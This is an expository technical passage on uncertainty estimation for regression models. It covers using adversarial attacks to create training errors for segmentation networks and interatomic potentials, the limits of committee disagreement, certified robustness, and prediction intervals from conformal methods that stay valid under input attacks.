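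Under squared error, regret is the squared distance between the prediction and the correct average output. Without target noise, it is the square of the true error, which was 0.11² = 0.0121 at the attacked input in the earlier example. Measuring regret requires knowing the correct distribution of targets, so Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people had labelled each image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels per photograph, and APPA-REAL has several guesses of each person's age. They scored the age predictions by absolute error.

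These are the rank correlations between each task's ordering of the methods and the ordering by regret, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Compared with the ranking by regret | CIFAR-10H | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, different random seed | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Detecting similar but unfamiliar images | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 | 0.47 |
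| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.08 |

Random variation in training cannot explain these differences, because the ranking by regret was stable across seeds. The tasks reward different things. The best possible out-of-distribution detector compares how common an input is inside and outside the training distribution, and does not use the size of the prediction error. The best choice for active learning is the example that most improves the retrained model across all inputs, which may not be the example with the largest current error. Selective prediction agreed with regret mainly because inputs with high total error usually had high regret too. On another dataset, Treeversity#6, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25 when the networks trained on the full distribution of labels.

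This matters for the depth experiment because Amini and colleagues presented their attack as a test of out-of-distribution inputs. A method that flags attacked photographs as unusual may still rank the errors within them poorly.

Paplhám and colleagues did not test attacks, but one of their examples suggests that attacks would add another ranking. The example is a one-dimensional regression problem with a region where the target oscillates quickly, one with little training data and one with high noise. Selective prediction rejects the noisy region, out-of-distribution detection rejects the sparse one, and regret-based rejection removes the places where the fitted curve is wrong. An error attack with a small budget finds the places where the fitted curve is steepest, even if the curve is correct there.

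## Using attacks to supply the missing large errors

An uncertainty estimator that learns from residuals has few large ones to train on, but a developer can use an attack to produce as many as needed. Measuring the error on an attacked input requires the correct output for that input. For a photograph, the original labels usually still apply. Moving a molecule's atoms changes its correct energy, but a quantum-mechanical calculation can supply the new value.

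### Local attacks on a segmentation network

Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, used attacks this way in segmentation. They wanted to detect unfamiliar objects in images that a network labels pixel by pixel. For this they trained a second network, ObsNet, which observes the segmentation network and flags the pixels it has probably mislabelled. The supplement to *Triggering Failures* notes that ObsNet's training contains few errors. To obtain more, Besnier and colleagues attacked the segmentation network:

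1. Choose a region of a training image.
2. Add an adversarial perturbation inside that region only.
3. Run the segmentation network and compare its labels with the correct ones.
4. Train ObsNet to flag the pixels with wrong labels.

Limiting the attack to one region imitates an unfamiliar object in an otherwise normal scene. Besnier and colleagues compared ObsNet with ten recent methods on three datasets and report that it was among the best in both accuracy and speed. The task was to find unfamiliar objects, not attacked pixels, so ObsNet must have learned more than what the perturbation looks like.

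The same four steps could work for a depth network, with the absolute error in metres as the second network's target. However, the attacked images could inflate the predicted errors, just as giving large residuals extra weight does. This matters less for ObsNet, which only has to rank pixels. In regression, the developer would have to recalibrate the predictor on unattacked, held-out images.

The error predictor might also learn to recognise the texture of the attack instead of signs of failure. Also training it on images with random noise of the same size as the attack, whose errors are mostly small, would make this shortcut less useful. Bramlage and Curio used a simpler method, blurred probe images, to get larger errors with reliable targets without an attack.

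### Forces on atoms

A neural interatomic potential is a regression model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to the atom's position, so differentiating the network also gives the forces. Molecular dynamics simulations use these forces to move the atoms in many tiny time steps. If one bad prediction pushes two atoms too close together, the next predictions are usually worse, and the simulated molecule can fall apart.

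The training targets usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is far slower than the network. DFT is itself an approximation, so a prediction counts as correct here if it matches the reference method. A developer can measure the network's true error on any structure, including one produced by an attack, by running the reference method on it.

Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, attack the model's uncertainty, which can be computed without a reference value, and run the reference method only on the final structure of each attack. In their ammonia experiment, each round had 30 attacks of 60 steps. Attacking the true error would have required at least 1,800 DFT calculations per round instead of 30.

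### Disagreement weighted by likelihood

The uncertainty comes from an ensemble, which chemists call a committee. With M networks and n atoms, it is the variance of the predicted forces:

$$\sigma_F^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{3n}\sum_{i,j}\big(F_{ij}^{(m)} - \bar F_{ij}\big)^2$$

Here i runs over the atoms and j over the three directions in space. Maximising this variance alone could tear the molecule apart, since the networks disagree most about structures that never occur. A perturbation budget would prevent this, but Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues limit the energy instead. They multiply the variance by the probability that the structure would occur at temperature T:

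$$\max_\delta\ p(X_\delta)\,\sigma_F^2(X_\delta), \qquad p(X_\delta) = \frac{1}{Q}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\bar E(X_\delta)}{kT}\Big)$$

Ē is the committee's average predicted energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and Q is a constant computed from the training data. Taking logarithms turns the objective into ln σ_F² − Ē/kT plus a constant. The attack therefore accepts an energy increase of kT only if the variance grows by a factor of at least e, about 2.7. For ammonia, the researchers set kT to 20 kilocalories per mole, more than 30 times its value at room temperature, so that the uncertainty would limit the search more than the energy did.

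The complete procedure runs in rounds:

1. Train several networks, five in these experiments.
2. Take a known structure and shift its atoms slightly at random.
3. Move the atoms up the gradient of the objective for a fixed number of steps.
4. Where necessary, drop near-duplicates and structures on which the networks disagree no more than on most of the training data.
5. Compute the correct energies and forces of the remaining structures.
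6. Add them to the training data and retrain.

The likelihood term depends on the network's energy prediction, which may be wrong far from the data. In a one-dimensional test, some networks predicted negative energies far outside the training range, so the objective would have kept growing as the search moved away. The fixed number of steps kept the search from going too far.

The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. In the same test, the variance of the forces separated familiar from unfamiliar positions better than the variance of the energies. But at the top of the barrier between two energy valleys, the networks all predicted a force near zero, so the force variance dropped even though their predicted energies differed. An attack that maximizes force variance could therefore miss the point that determines the height of the barrier.

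### From a double well to ammonia and alanine dipeptide

In the first full experiment, the energy depended on two coordinates and had two valleys. The training data came only from the deeper valley, and the first networks predicted only one. Their disagreement was high in the other valley, so the attacks moved there, and after several rounds the networks reproduced both valleys and the barrier between them.

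Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues repeated this more than 100 times and compared it with randomly displacing the training points. The random method collected more data, but its final median error was two to three times higher. Its median sampled energy was ten times higher, because many points landed outside the valleys.

The second experiment used ammonia, whose nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of the three hydrogen atoms, like an umbrella turning inside out. The networks were first trained on 78 structures close to the molecule's resting shape, and they underestimated the energy barrier for this movement by about 1 kilocalorie per mole. After one round of 30 attacks, the error was below 0.25 kilocalories per mole, though nobody had added the path through the plane to the training data. A committee trained on random displacements overestimated the barrier.

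The attacks also made simulations more stable. The first networks produced no stable trajectories at temperatures between 500 and 1,000 kelvin. After two rounds of attacks, 83% of trajectories were stable, compared with 63% for the committee trained on random displacements. The attacks added 60 structures to the training data and the random displacements apparently added only 30, so the extra data may explain part of the difference. Random displacements slightly improved predictions at high energies, which ordinary simulations rarely reach.

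Alanine dipeptide, a small flexible molecule, needed a different kind of perturbation. Its shape depends mainly on two rotation angles, and shifting atoms individually hardly changes them. Three rounds of such shifts enlarged the training set by about 20% but did not make the simulations more stable. After six rounds of 50 attacks that changed the two angles directly, simulations stayed stable for much longer. These attacks added at most 300 structures to the 10,000 from molecular dynamics. The reference method here was a classical formula that needs little computation, not DFT.

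They discarded structures with extremely high energies because these interfered with training. As a result, simulations that started near those structures remained unstable, and the uncertainty there remained high. Some of the structures where an attack finds the largest errors are therefore not worth training on, at least if the model will never be used on such structures.

### Searching for an error of a chosen size

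An attack that maximises disagreement gives no control over how large the real error will be. *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Calibrated Adversarial Geometry Optimization (CAGO). CAGO converts the committee's standard deviation into an expected error, then searches for structures where that expected error has a chosen value.

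The conversion is a power law:

$$\sigma_{\text{cal}} = a\,\hat\sigma^{\,b}$$

They fit a and b by minimising the Gaussian NLL on held-out structures. For forces in liquid water, measured in electronvolts per ångström, a was 0.609 and b was 0.506. With these values, a committee standard deviation of 10 millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å) corresponds to an expected error of about 59 meV/Å, and a standard deviation of 100 meV/Å corresponds to about 190 meV/Å. Because b is close to one half, the expected error doubles when the standard deviation grows roughly fourfold.

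The search then minimises the squared distance between each atom's calibrated uncertainty and the target error:

$$\min_x\ \sum_{i}\big(\sigma_{\text{cal},i}(x) - \Delta\big)^2$$

Δ is the target error. An optional second term keeps the forces small. The sum pushes every atom towards the target, whereas other ways of distorting structures often concentrate the uncertainty in a few atoms. CAGO estimates the gradient by shifting one coordinate at a time, so it works with any potential that predicts forces. For a box of 64 water molecules this takes 583 evaluations per gradient, but the networks are fast and the evaluations can run in parallel.

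Cezar and colleagues applied CAGO to 40 water structures to test how closely the real errors matched the target. They used an existing neural potential as the reference, so obtaining the correct forces took little computation. With calibration, the mean error was close to the target for targets up to about 200 meV/Å. Without calibration, it was about twice the target, consistent with the fitted power law. Errors on ordinary molecular-dynamics structures were about half those on the calibrated adversarial ones.

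For targets above 200 meV/Å, the real errors were larger than the target. Cezar and colleagues attribute this to the calibration data containing few large errors, so the method is least accurate for the errors that are hardest to obtain in other ways. Calibration needed about ten networks, but the search worked well with only a few.

### Water from a single structure

Cezar and colleagues then used CAGO in a training loop with a more accurate but computationally demanding form of DFT. They began with a single structure of 64 water molecules. In each round after the first two, they ran molecular dynamics with the current networks, distorted structures from the simulation with CAGO, and computed the correct energies and forces for the distorted structures. They discarded structures with extreme forces or with atoms too close together.

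They tried two network designs, Allegro and DeePMD, and called a network stable if three simulations of 2 nanoseconds all finished without atoms colliding or the density running away. The table adds an earlier study for comparison, in which Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues applied their attack to a zeolite, a porous mineral, together with an organic molecule:

| System | Starting structures | Structures needed | Result |
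|---|---|---|---|
| Water, Allegro, target 100 meV/Å | 1 | About 80 | All networks stable |
| Water, DeePMD, target 200 meV/Å | 1 | About 220 | All networks stable |
| Water, DeePMD, target 100 meV/Å | 1 | About 350 | All networks stable |
| Water in a metal-organic framework, Allegro | 11 | About 250 | Measured properties converged |
| Zeolite with an organic molecule | 17,492 | 573 more | 97% stable |

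The metal-organic framework UiO-66 is a porous, zirconium-containing crystal that can take up water. The predictions of the neural networks for water converged to consistent values for density, diffusion and the number of neighbours around each molecule. Their average force error on ordinary water structures fell to 37 meV/Å for Allegro and 63 meV/Å for DeePMD, although most of the training structures were distorted.

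An earlier study trained DeePMD on 10,000 water structures, and its simulations remained stable for only 0.247 nanoseconds on average. Training on a few hundred structures looks very efficient by comparison, but the two studies used different reference methods and conditions. Cezar and colleagues compare their results with published work, not with the same loop without the adversarial step, so it is uncertain how much the attacks contributed. Allegro's lead over DeePMD also suggests that the network design matters a great deal. Each structure of 64 water molecules contains 576 force values, so 80 structures supply about 46,000 regression targets.

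### The place of attacks in current practice

Both methods use uncertainty to choose new training examples, so they are forms of active learning. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than seventy studies, mostly from 2020 to 2026. They distinguish how a method generates candidate structures from how it chooses among them. An attack does both at once by building structures on which the networks disagree.

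Many of the successes in the review did not use an attack. One committee for water needed 814 reference calculations to describe the liquid, several forms of ice and the surface between water and air. A Gaussian-process potential for silver iodide needed only 39, because the simulation paused for a DFT calculation whenever the uncertainty was too high. Needing a few hundred structures is therefore good but not exceptional.

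Other methods serve the same purpose as the attacks. Uncertainty-driven dynamics adds a force that pushes a simulation towards structures on which the networks disagree. For acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms, this produced 90 jumps in half a nanosecond at 350 kelvin, while an ordinary simulation at that temperature produced none. Another method, an uncertainty attack without gradients, assembles hypothetical crystals to maximise the disagreement between three networks. It reduced the energy error for a set of five elements from about 0.6 to 0.045 electronvolts per atom, using 3,373 crystals.

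Chepkasov and colleagues also warn that data chosen this way do not represent ordinary use, so a test set drawn from the same collection can give a misleading estimate of the model's accuracy. In at least one case, random selection produced a better model. In a study of carbon, a method designed to select varied structures collected too many distorted ones, so the researchers replaced a fifth of them with structures close to equilibrium.

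Training on a large error may also fail to improve the model. Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) studied a nickel–aluminium alloy in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* In large, perfect crystals, the most uncertain atoms had unusual surroundings and large force errors, so the high uncertainty was justified. Yet adding crystals of 500 atoms to the training data reduced the highest force variance by only about 0.0001 (eV/Å)². Adding smaller crystals with a missing atom reduced the variance for defective crystals by about 0.01 (eV/Å)².

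The defective crystals started with a much higher variance, so it could fall further. But the variance for perfect crystals still rose with size after the networks had trained on large ones. Lortaraprasert and colleagues suspect the cause is the training loss, which averages over all atoms. If each structure counts equally, a badly predicted atom has ten times as much influence in a crystal of 50 atoms as in one of 500. This may affect CAGO less because it raises the uncertainty of every atom, but nobody in either study tested that.

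### Errors on which the networks agree

An attack guided by disagreement between networks cannot find an error that all the networks share. Suppose three networks predict forces of 490, 500 and 510 meV/Å on an atom, and the correct force is 1,500 meV/Å. The committee's standard deviation is 10 meV/Å, which CAGO's power law for water converts to an expected error of 59 meV/Å. The real error is about 1,000 meV/Å. Because the expected error is below 100 meV/Å, a search for errors of that size would move the atom until the networks disagreed more, which might take it out of the region where they are wrong.

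Calibration can make the expected error right on average and still miss individual confident errors, because it gives the same expected error to every prediction with the same committee spread. The opposite mistake, a high variance on an accurate prediction, does less harm. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues found that this can happen because networks can interpolate well in a region with little data. The developer then wastes a DFT calculation but learns that the prediction was good.

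The method succeeds when the networks are wrong in different ways. In the double well, the first networks were all wrong about the second valley, but their predictions differed, so the attack found it. If all five had predicted the same steep slope there, their variance would have been low and the likelihood term would have kept the search away.

How often networks agree on a wrong answer depends on the system. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested four networks on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.229. They also used above-median disagreement to predict which molecules had errors above 1.64 kilocalories per mole. This was right for 57.6% of molecules, while calling every prediction reliable would have been right for 60%.

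That comparison is somewhat harsh, because a median split always labels half the predictions unreliable, and only 40% were. A random split would have been right half the time. Even so, the figures imply that about 40% of the unreliable predictions were in the half with less disagreement. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a more favourable result for committees, from a benchmark of defects in metals in which the disagreement between six networks had rank correlations of 0.88 with energy error and 0.70 with force error.

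Mehdi and colleagues also cite evidence that disagreement can level off or fall as errors grow on unfamiliar structures. An attack that follows the gradient of disagreement could then stop before reaching the worst predictions, or move away from them.

ObsNet's training data avoid this particular problem because the attack targets the segmentation network, so it can produce errors whether or not ObsNet already predicts them. This is possible because the original labels still apply to the attacked image. For atoms, a joint search for large errors with low uncertainty would need the correct forces at every step. DFT is usually too slow for this, but the search would be feasible with a faster reference, such as the neural potential in CAGO's first test or the classical formula for alanine dipeptide.

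Mehdi and colleagues' own method, PROBE, learns from measured errors instead of disagreement. It is a small classifier that takes the internal features of a frozen potential as input and estimates whether a prediction's error is above a threshold. PROBE was right for 71.6% of the molecules overall, and for 93.2% when limited to the 23.9% of molecules on which it was most confident. It can learn to flag errors that a committee's members share if its training data contain similar ones. But it trains on ordinary errors, few of which are very large. An attack guided by its output would miss any errors that PROBE had not learned to recognize.

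Developers can also run some of their DFT calculations on structures chosen at random from ordinary simulations. This can find large errors that the uncertainty estimate misses, but only as often as they occur. If 1% of structures have such errors, 100 random calculations find one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

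## Prediction intervals that hold under attack

A certificate is better evidence of robustness than a failed attack, because a stronger attack may succeed. It proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the output by more than a stated amount. The same idea can help prediction intervals keep their coverage when someone alters the inputs within that budget.

### Two bounds on the worst case

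As before, let D be the largest possible change in a prediction within the budget. An attack gives a lower bound on D, and a certificate gives an upper bound:

$$\text{change found by an attack} \ \le\ D\ \le\ \text{certified change}$$

*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Suppose an attack changes a predicted distance by 0.5 metres and a certificate limits the change to 0.8 metres. A robot that can tolerate a change of 1 metre is safe from such perturbations, but one that can tolerate only 0.3 metres is not. If the tolerance is 0.6 metres, the two results are not enough to determine whether the robot is safe.

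The program that computes a certificate is called a verifier. A complete verifier finds D exactly, but this can take exponentially long for a neural network. Incomplete verifiers compute only an upper bound on D. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), interval bound propagation is the incomplete method that needs the least computation. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take.

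These bounds can be very loose. Suppose an attacker can set an input x anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Two units compute 5 + 10x and 5 + 8x, and the network predicts 10 plus the first minus the second. The prediction is then 10 + 2x, so it stays between 9.8 and 10.2. Interval bound propagation finds that the first unit lies between 4 and 6 and the second between 4.2 and 5.8. It then combines the highest value of one with the lowest of the other, although no single x produces both, and gets a range from 8.2 to 11.8. The certified maximum change is 1.8, nine times the true maximum of 0.2. An incomplete verifier certifies only properties that hold, though, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, it may fail to certify some of them.

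### A certificate for a smoothed prediction

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the predictions, and this average changes more slowly with the input than the original network may. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derived certificates for this averaged prediction. If the noise has standard deviation s, the predictions under noise have variance C, and the user can tolerate a change of t, then no L2 perturbation smaller than R can exceed that tolerance:

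$$R = s\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1 + t^2/C\big)}$$

With s = 0.5, C = 1 square metre and t = 0.5 metres, R is about 0.24. Zhang and Frank also derived a tighter formula that uses the gradient of the averaged prediction. If that gradient is zero in this example, R rises to about 0.40.

In a regression test, where a network predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, using the gradient gave clearly larger certified radii than the best earlier method. In practice, C and the gradient have to be estimated from random samples, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. It guarantees only that the prediction is stable, not that it is accurate.

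### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses observed errors to build intervals that contain the target with a chosen probability. The split version works with any trained regression model. For a target coverage of 1 − α:

1. Set aside n calibration examples that the model does not train on.
2. Compute the absolute residual of each one.
3. Sort the residuals and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
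4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose nine calibration residuals, in metres, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 3.0. For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest residual, 1.1. If the model predicts 10 metres for a new photograph, the interval runs from 8.9 to 11.1.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the ten examples (nine for calibration and one new) is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it. The new residual is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so there is an 80% probability that it ranks among the lowest eight and the interval contains the new value. The argument does not assume Gaussian errors or an accurate model, since a poor model gets wide intervals. But a finite interval requires enough calibration data. For 95% coverage,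 the interval would use the tenth-smallest calibration residual, and with only nine residuals it has to be infinite.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Across sets of nine examples, the actual coverage varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for sets of 1,000. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a stricter rule that makes coverage below the target unlikely for the calibration set actually used. With 1,000 examples, the rule requires calibrating for about 84% coverage to be 95% sure of getting at least 80%.

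### Conformalized quantile regression

The intervals above have the same width for every input. Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the width vary. For 80% intervals, the developer trains one model to predict the 10th percentile of the target and another to predict the 90th. *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* (2026) explains that training these models only requires replacing the usual loss with the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions differently. For the 10th percentile, a prediction 1 metre above the target has a loss of 0.9, and a prediction 1 metre below it has a loss of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when about a tenth of the targets lie below the prediction.

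These percentiles may be wrong, so the method corrects them on calibration data. With predicted percentiles l(x) and u(x), the score of an example is

$$S(x, y) = \max\{\,l(x) - y,\ \ y - u(x)\,\}$$

The score is positive if the target is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. For an interval from 9 to 11 metres, a target of 11.4 scores 0.4 and a target of 10.2 scores −0.8. The developer sorts the scores, finds q as before, and moves both ends outwards by q. If q is 0.3, the interval becomes 8.7 to 11.3, and if q is negative, the interval shrinks.

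### Poor coverage where errors are large

Conformal coverage is an average over inputs, so good coverage of ordinary cases can offset poor coverage of difficult ones. In the earlier example, errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in ordinary rooms and 5 metres in the one room in 1,000 with a glass wall. Fixed-width intervals that cover 90% of all targets extend about 0.8 metres either side of the prediction. They contain only about 13% of the targets in rooms with a glass wall, even though the 90% guarantee holds exactly.

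Quantile regression helps if the two percentile models have learned to predict values further apart when the input shows glass, but learning this requires examples of large errors, which are scarce. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists other approaches that have improved coverage for particular inputs in practice, such as giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input.

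### How attacks break the guarantee and a wider interval restores it

An attacker who perturbs the test inputs but not the calibration inputs breaks exchangeability. Suppose the attack can add up to 0.4 metres to any residual. The interval still extends 1.1 metres each way, so it is guaranteed to contain the target only if the residual was at most 0.7 metres before the attack. Six of the nine calibration residuals are that small, so coverage could fall from 80% to roughly two-thirds.

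If no perturbation within the budget can raise the score by more than M, using q + M as the threshold restores the guarantee. This is because the attacked score is at most the original score plus M, and the original score is at most q with probability at least 80%. With M = 0.4, the intervals extend 1.5 metres each way.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) explains the same idea in terms of sets. The widened interval at the perturbed input contains the ordinary interval at the original input. If the attacker moves the prediction from 10 to 10.4, the widened interval runs from 8.9 to 11.9, which contains the original interval of 8.9 to 11.1.

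This guarantee applies to the original target. If the perturbation also changes the correct output, the interval may need to be even wider. In the earlier example with the output 2a − b, the correct output can change by up to 0.3 within the budget. If the targets have no noise, adding another 0.3 on each side is enough to cover the correct output for the perturbed input too.

### Verifiably robust conformal prediction

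*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduces VRCP, a method with two versions that uses a neural network verifier to bound the scores. The paper describes VRCP as the first robust conformal method to support regression. For regression, it combines VRCP with conformalized quantile regression.

VRCP–I calibrates as usual and runs the verifier on each new input. The verifier finds how low the lower percentile and how high the upper percentile could go for any input within ε of the one received. VRCP–I subtracts q from the first value and adds q to the second to get the robust interval, which must contain the original input's interval because the original input is within ε of the one received. For example, if the lower percentile could fall to 8.6, the upper percentile could rise to 11.5, and q is 0.3, then the robust interval is 8.3 to 11.8.

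VRCP–C runs the verifier during calibration. It replaces each calibration score with an upper bound on the worst score an attacker could cause, and finds q from these bounds. New inputs need no verification, so predictions are faster. However, the developer has to recalibrate to change ε, whereas VRCP–I can use a different ε for each input.

Jeary and colleagues tested both versions on three simulated games in which agents move among landmarks. The networks predicted percentiles of the total reward over five steps from the game's starting state. They used 1,000 examples for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and attacked the test inputs with FGSM under an L-infinity budget. The coverage target appears to be 90%, as in their image experiments.

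| Game | Method | Coverage, ε = 0.01 | Mean length, ε = 0.01 | Coverage, ε = 0.04 | Mean length, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Standard | 87.1% | 0.480 | 74.5% | 0.490 |
| | VRCP–I | 92.8% | 0.605 | 98.5% | 0.855 |
| | VRCP–C | 91.0% | 0.534 | 96.6% | 0.806 |
| Spread | Standard | 86.4% | 0.595 | 76.8% | 0.612 |
| | VRCP–I | 92.9% | 0.690 | 99.1% | 0.992 |
| | VRCP–C | 90.8% | 0.663 | 97.7% | 1.054 |
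| Push | Standard | 89.1% | 0.643 | 84.1% | 0.652 |
| | VRCP–I | 91.7% | 0.687 | 96.1% | 0.800 |
| | VRCP–C | 90.5% | 0.674 | 92.4% | 0.795 |

In the Adversary game, the larger attack reduced the coverage of the standard intervals by almost 13 percentage points, but their average length grew by only 2%, so monitoring the length would have given almost no warning of the lost coverage.

The robust intervals kept their coverage but were up to 75% longer than the standard ones. They also covered more targets than necessary, partly because the verifier's bounds are loose and partly because FGSM is a weak attack. A stronger attack could reduce the standard intervals' coverage below 74.5%. The robust intervals' guarantee is proven, so it does not depend on this test.

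The verifier limits the method. Jeary and colleagues expect complete verifiers to be too slow for large networks and incomplete verifiers to give bounds too loose to be useful.

### Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

The earlier robust methods used randomized smoothing and applied only to classifiers. Jeary and colleagues report that the first method's formal guarantee, published in 2021, turned out to be invalid. In their tests, a corrected version returned all ten classes for every CIFAR-10 image, which guarantees coverage but is uninformative.

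*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input, and its guarantee extends to regression without change. The method calibrates for coverage above the user's target, so that an attack cannot push coverage below it. With Gaussian noise and an L2 budget of half the noise's standard deviation, the standard smoothing bound requires calibrating for about 96.3% coverage to keep 90% under attack. The guarantee is very conservative because it uses no information about the inputs or the distribution of the scores.

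A network with a known Lipschitz constant L needs neither a verifier nor noise. Its prediction can move by at most Lε, so for absolute residuals the robust interval is

$$f(x) \pm (q + L\varepsilon)$$

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) built networks whose design keeps L at 1 under the L2 norm, in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. They tested them only on image classification and left regression to future work. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 0.02 and a 90% coverage target, their prediction sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average and took 0.012 seconds per image. A smoothing method returned all 1,000 classes and took 7.9 seconds. For regression, the formula takes just as little compute, but limiting L may make the model less accurate, which would increase q.

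Massena and colleagues also show how to keep the ordinary, narrower sets and measure how much an attack could reduce their coverage. For regression, this would mean counting the examples in an evaluation set whose residual plus Lε is at most q. With q = 1.1 and Lε = 0.4, these are the examples with residuals up to 0.7. After a correction for sampling error, their share is a lower bound on coverage under any attack within the budget, and the bounds hold for all budgets at once. The evaluation set must be separate from the calibration set. Massena and colleagues say two earlier papers overlooked this, which made their coverage guarantees incorrect.

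### Calibrating on attacked data

A simpler approach is to attack the calibration inputs too, which increases the calibration residuals and therefore q. If the attacker uses the same attack and budget, the calibration and test examples are exchangeable again.

The attacker's true budget is usually unknown, so *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) analyses what happens when the calibration and test attacks have different budgets. Coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack and falls with the strength of the test attack. A developer who accepts any coverage between 88% and 92% can therefore choose one calibration attack that works for a range of test attack strengths. The paper's approximation predicts that a stronger calibration attack shifts this range upwards without changing its width, but in the experiments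 the range also became wider.

The experiments used FGSM on four image classification datasets, and the theory also concerns class probabilities. The basic argument about exchangeability applies to regression, but the study did not test how large the tolerable range is there.

This approach gives no certificate, because the attack finds only a lower bound on each example's worst score, whereas VRCP–C uses an upper bound. If the developer calibrates with FGSM and the attacker uses PGD, the intervals may be too narrow.

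A certified interval protects against lost coverage, but an attacker can still try to make it uselessly wide. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that enlarges the prediction sets of image classifiers, and then trained classifiers to resist it. In regression, an attacker could similarly push the two predicted percentiles apart. Fixed-width intervals are immune to this, but their width cannot show which inputs are difficult.

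### Does training against error attacks steady the uncertainty?

Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples, makes the model's predictions harder for an attack to change, but it does not replace a robust conformal method. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) cites earlier evidence that standard conformal prediction still misses its target coverage on attacked data.

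Adversarial training may still make the uncertainty estimate harder to manipulate. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2026), Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues measured the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can reach within the budget. They report that models trained against error attacks also resist uncertainty attacks better, without a separate defence. They tested image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a segmentation model. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of a single network's output, so the results do not cover disagreement within an ensemble.

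Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a classifier less confident. Suppose an input belongs to class A with probability z, and an attack can shift the predicted probability by β. Training on attacked examples then leads to a prediction of

$$z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model predicts 0.74. It is harder for an attacker to make the model overconfident, but the model is underconfident when nobody attacks it.

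A similar side effect probably occurs in regression. Suppose a network's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an attack can push every prediction 0.5 metres further from its target without changing the predicted variance. Training on the attacked inputs with the Gaussian likelihood loss gives a predicted standard deviation of about 1.43 metres. On unattacked inputs, the stated 90% intervals would then contain about 98% of the targets.

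This calculation does not establish that the uncertainty becomes harder to move, which would need a test on regression networks.
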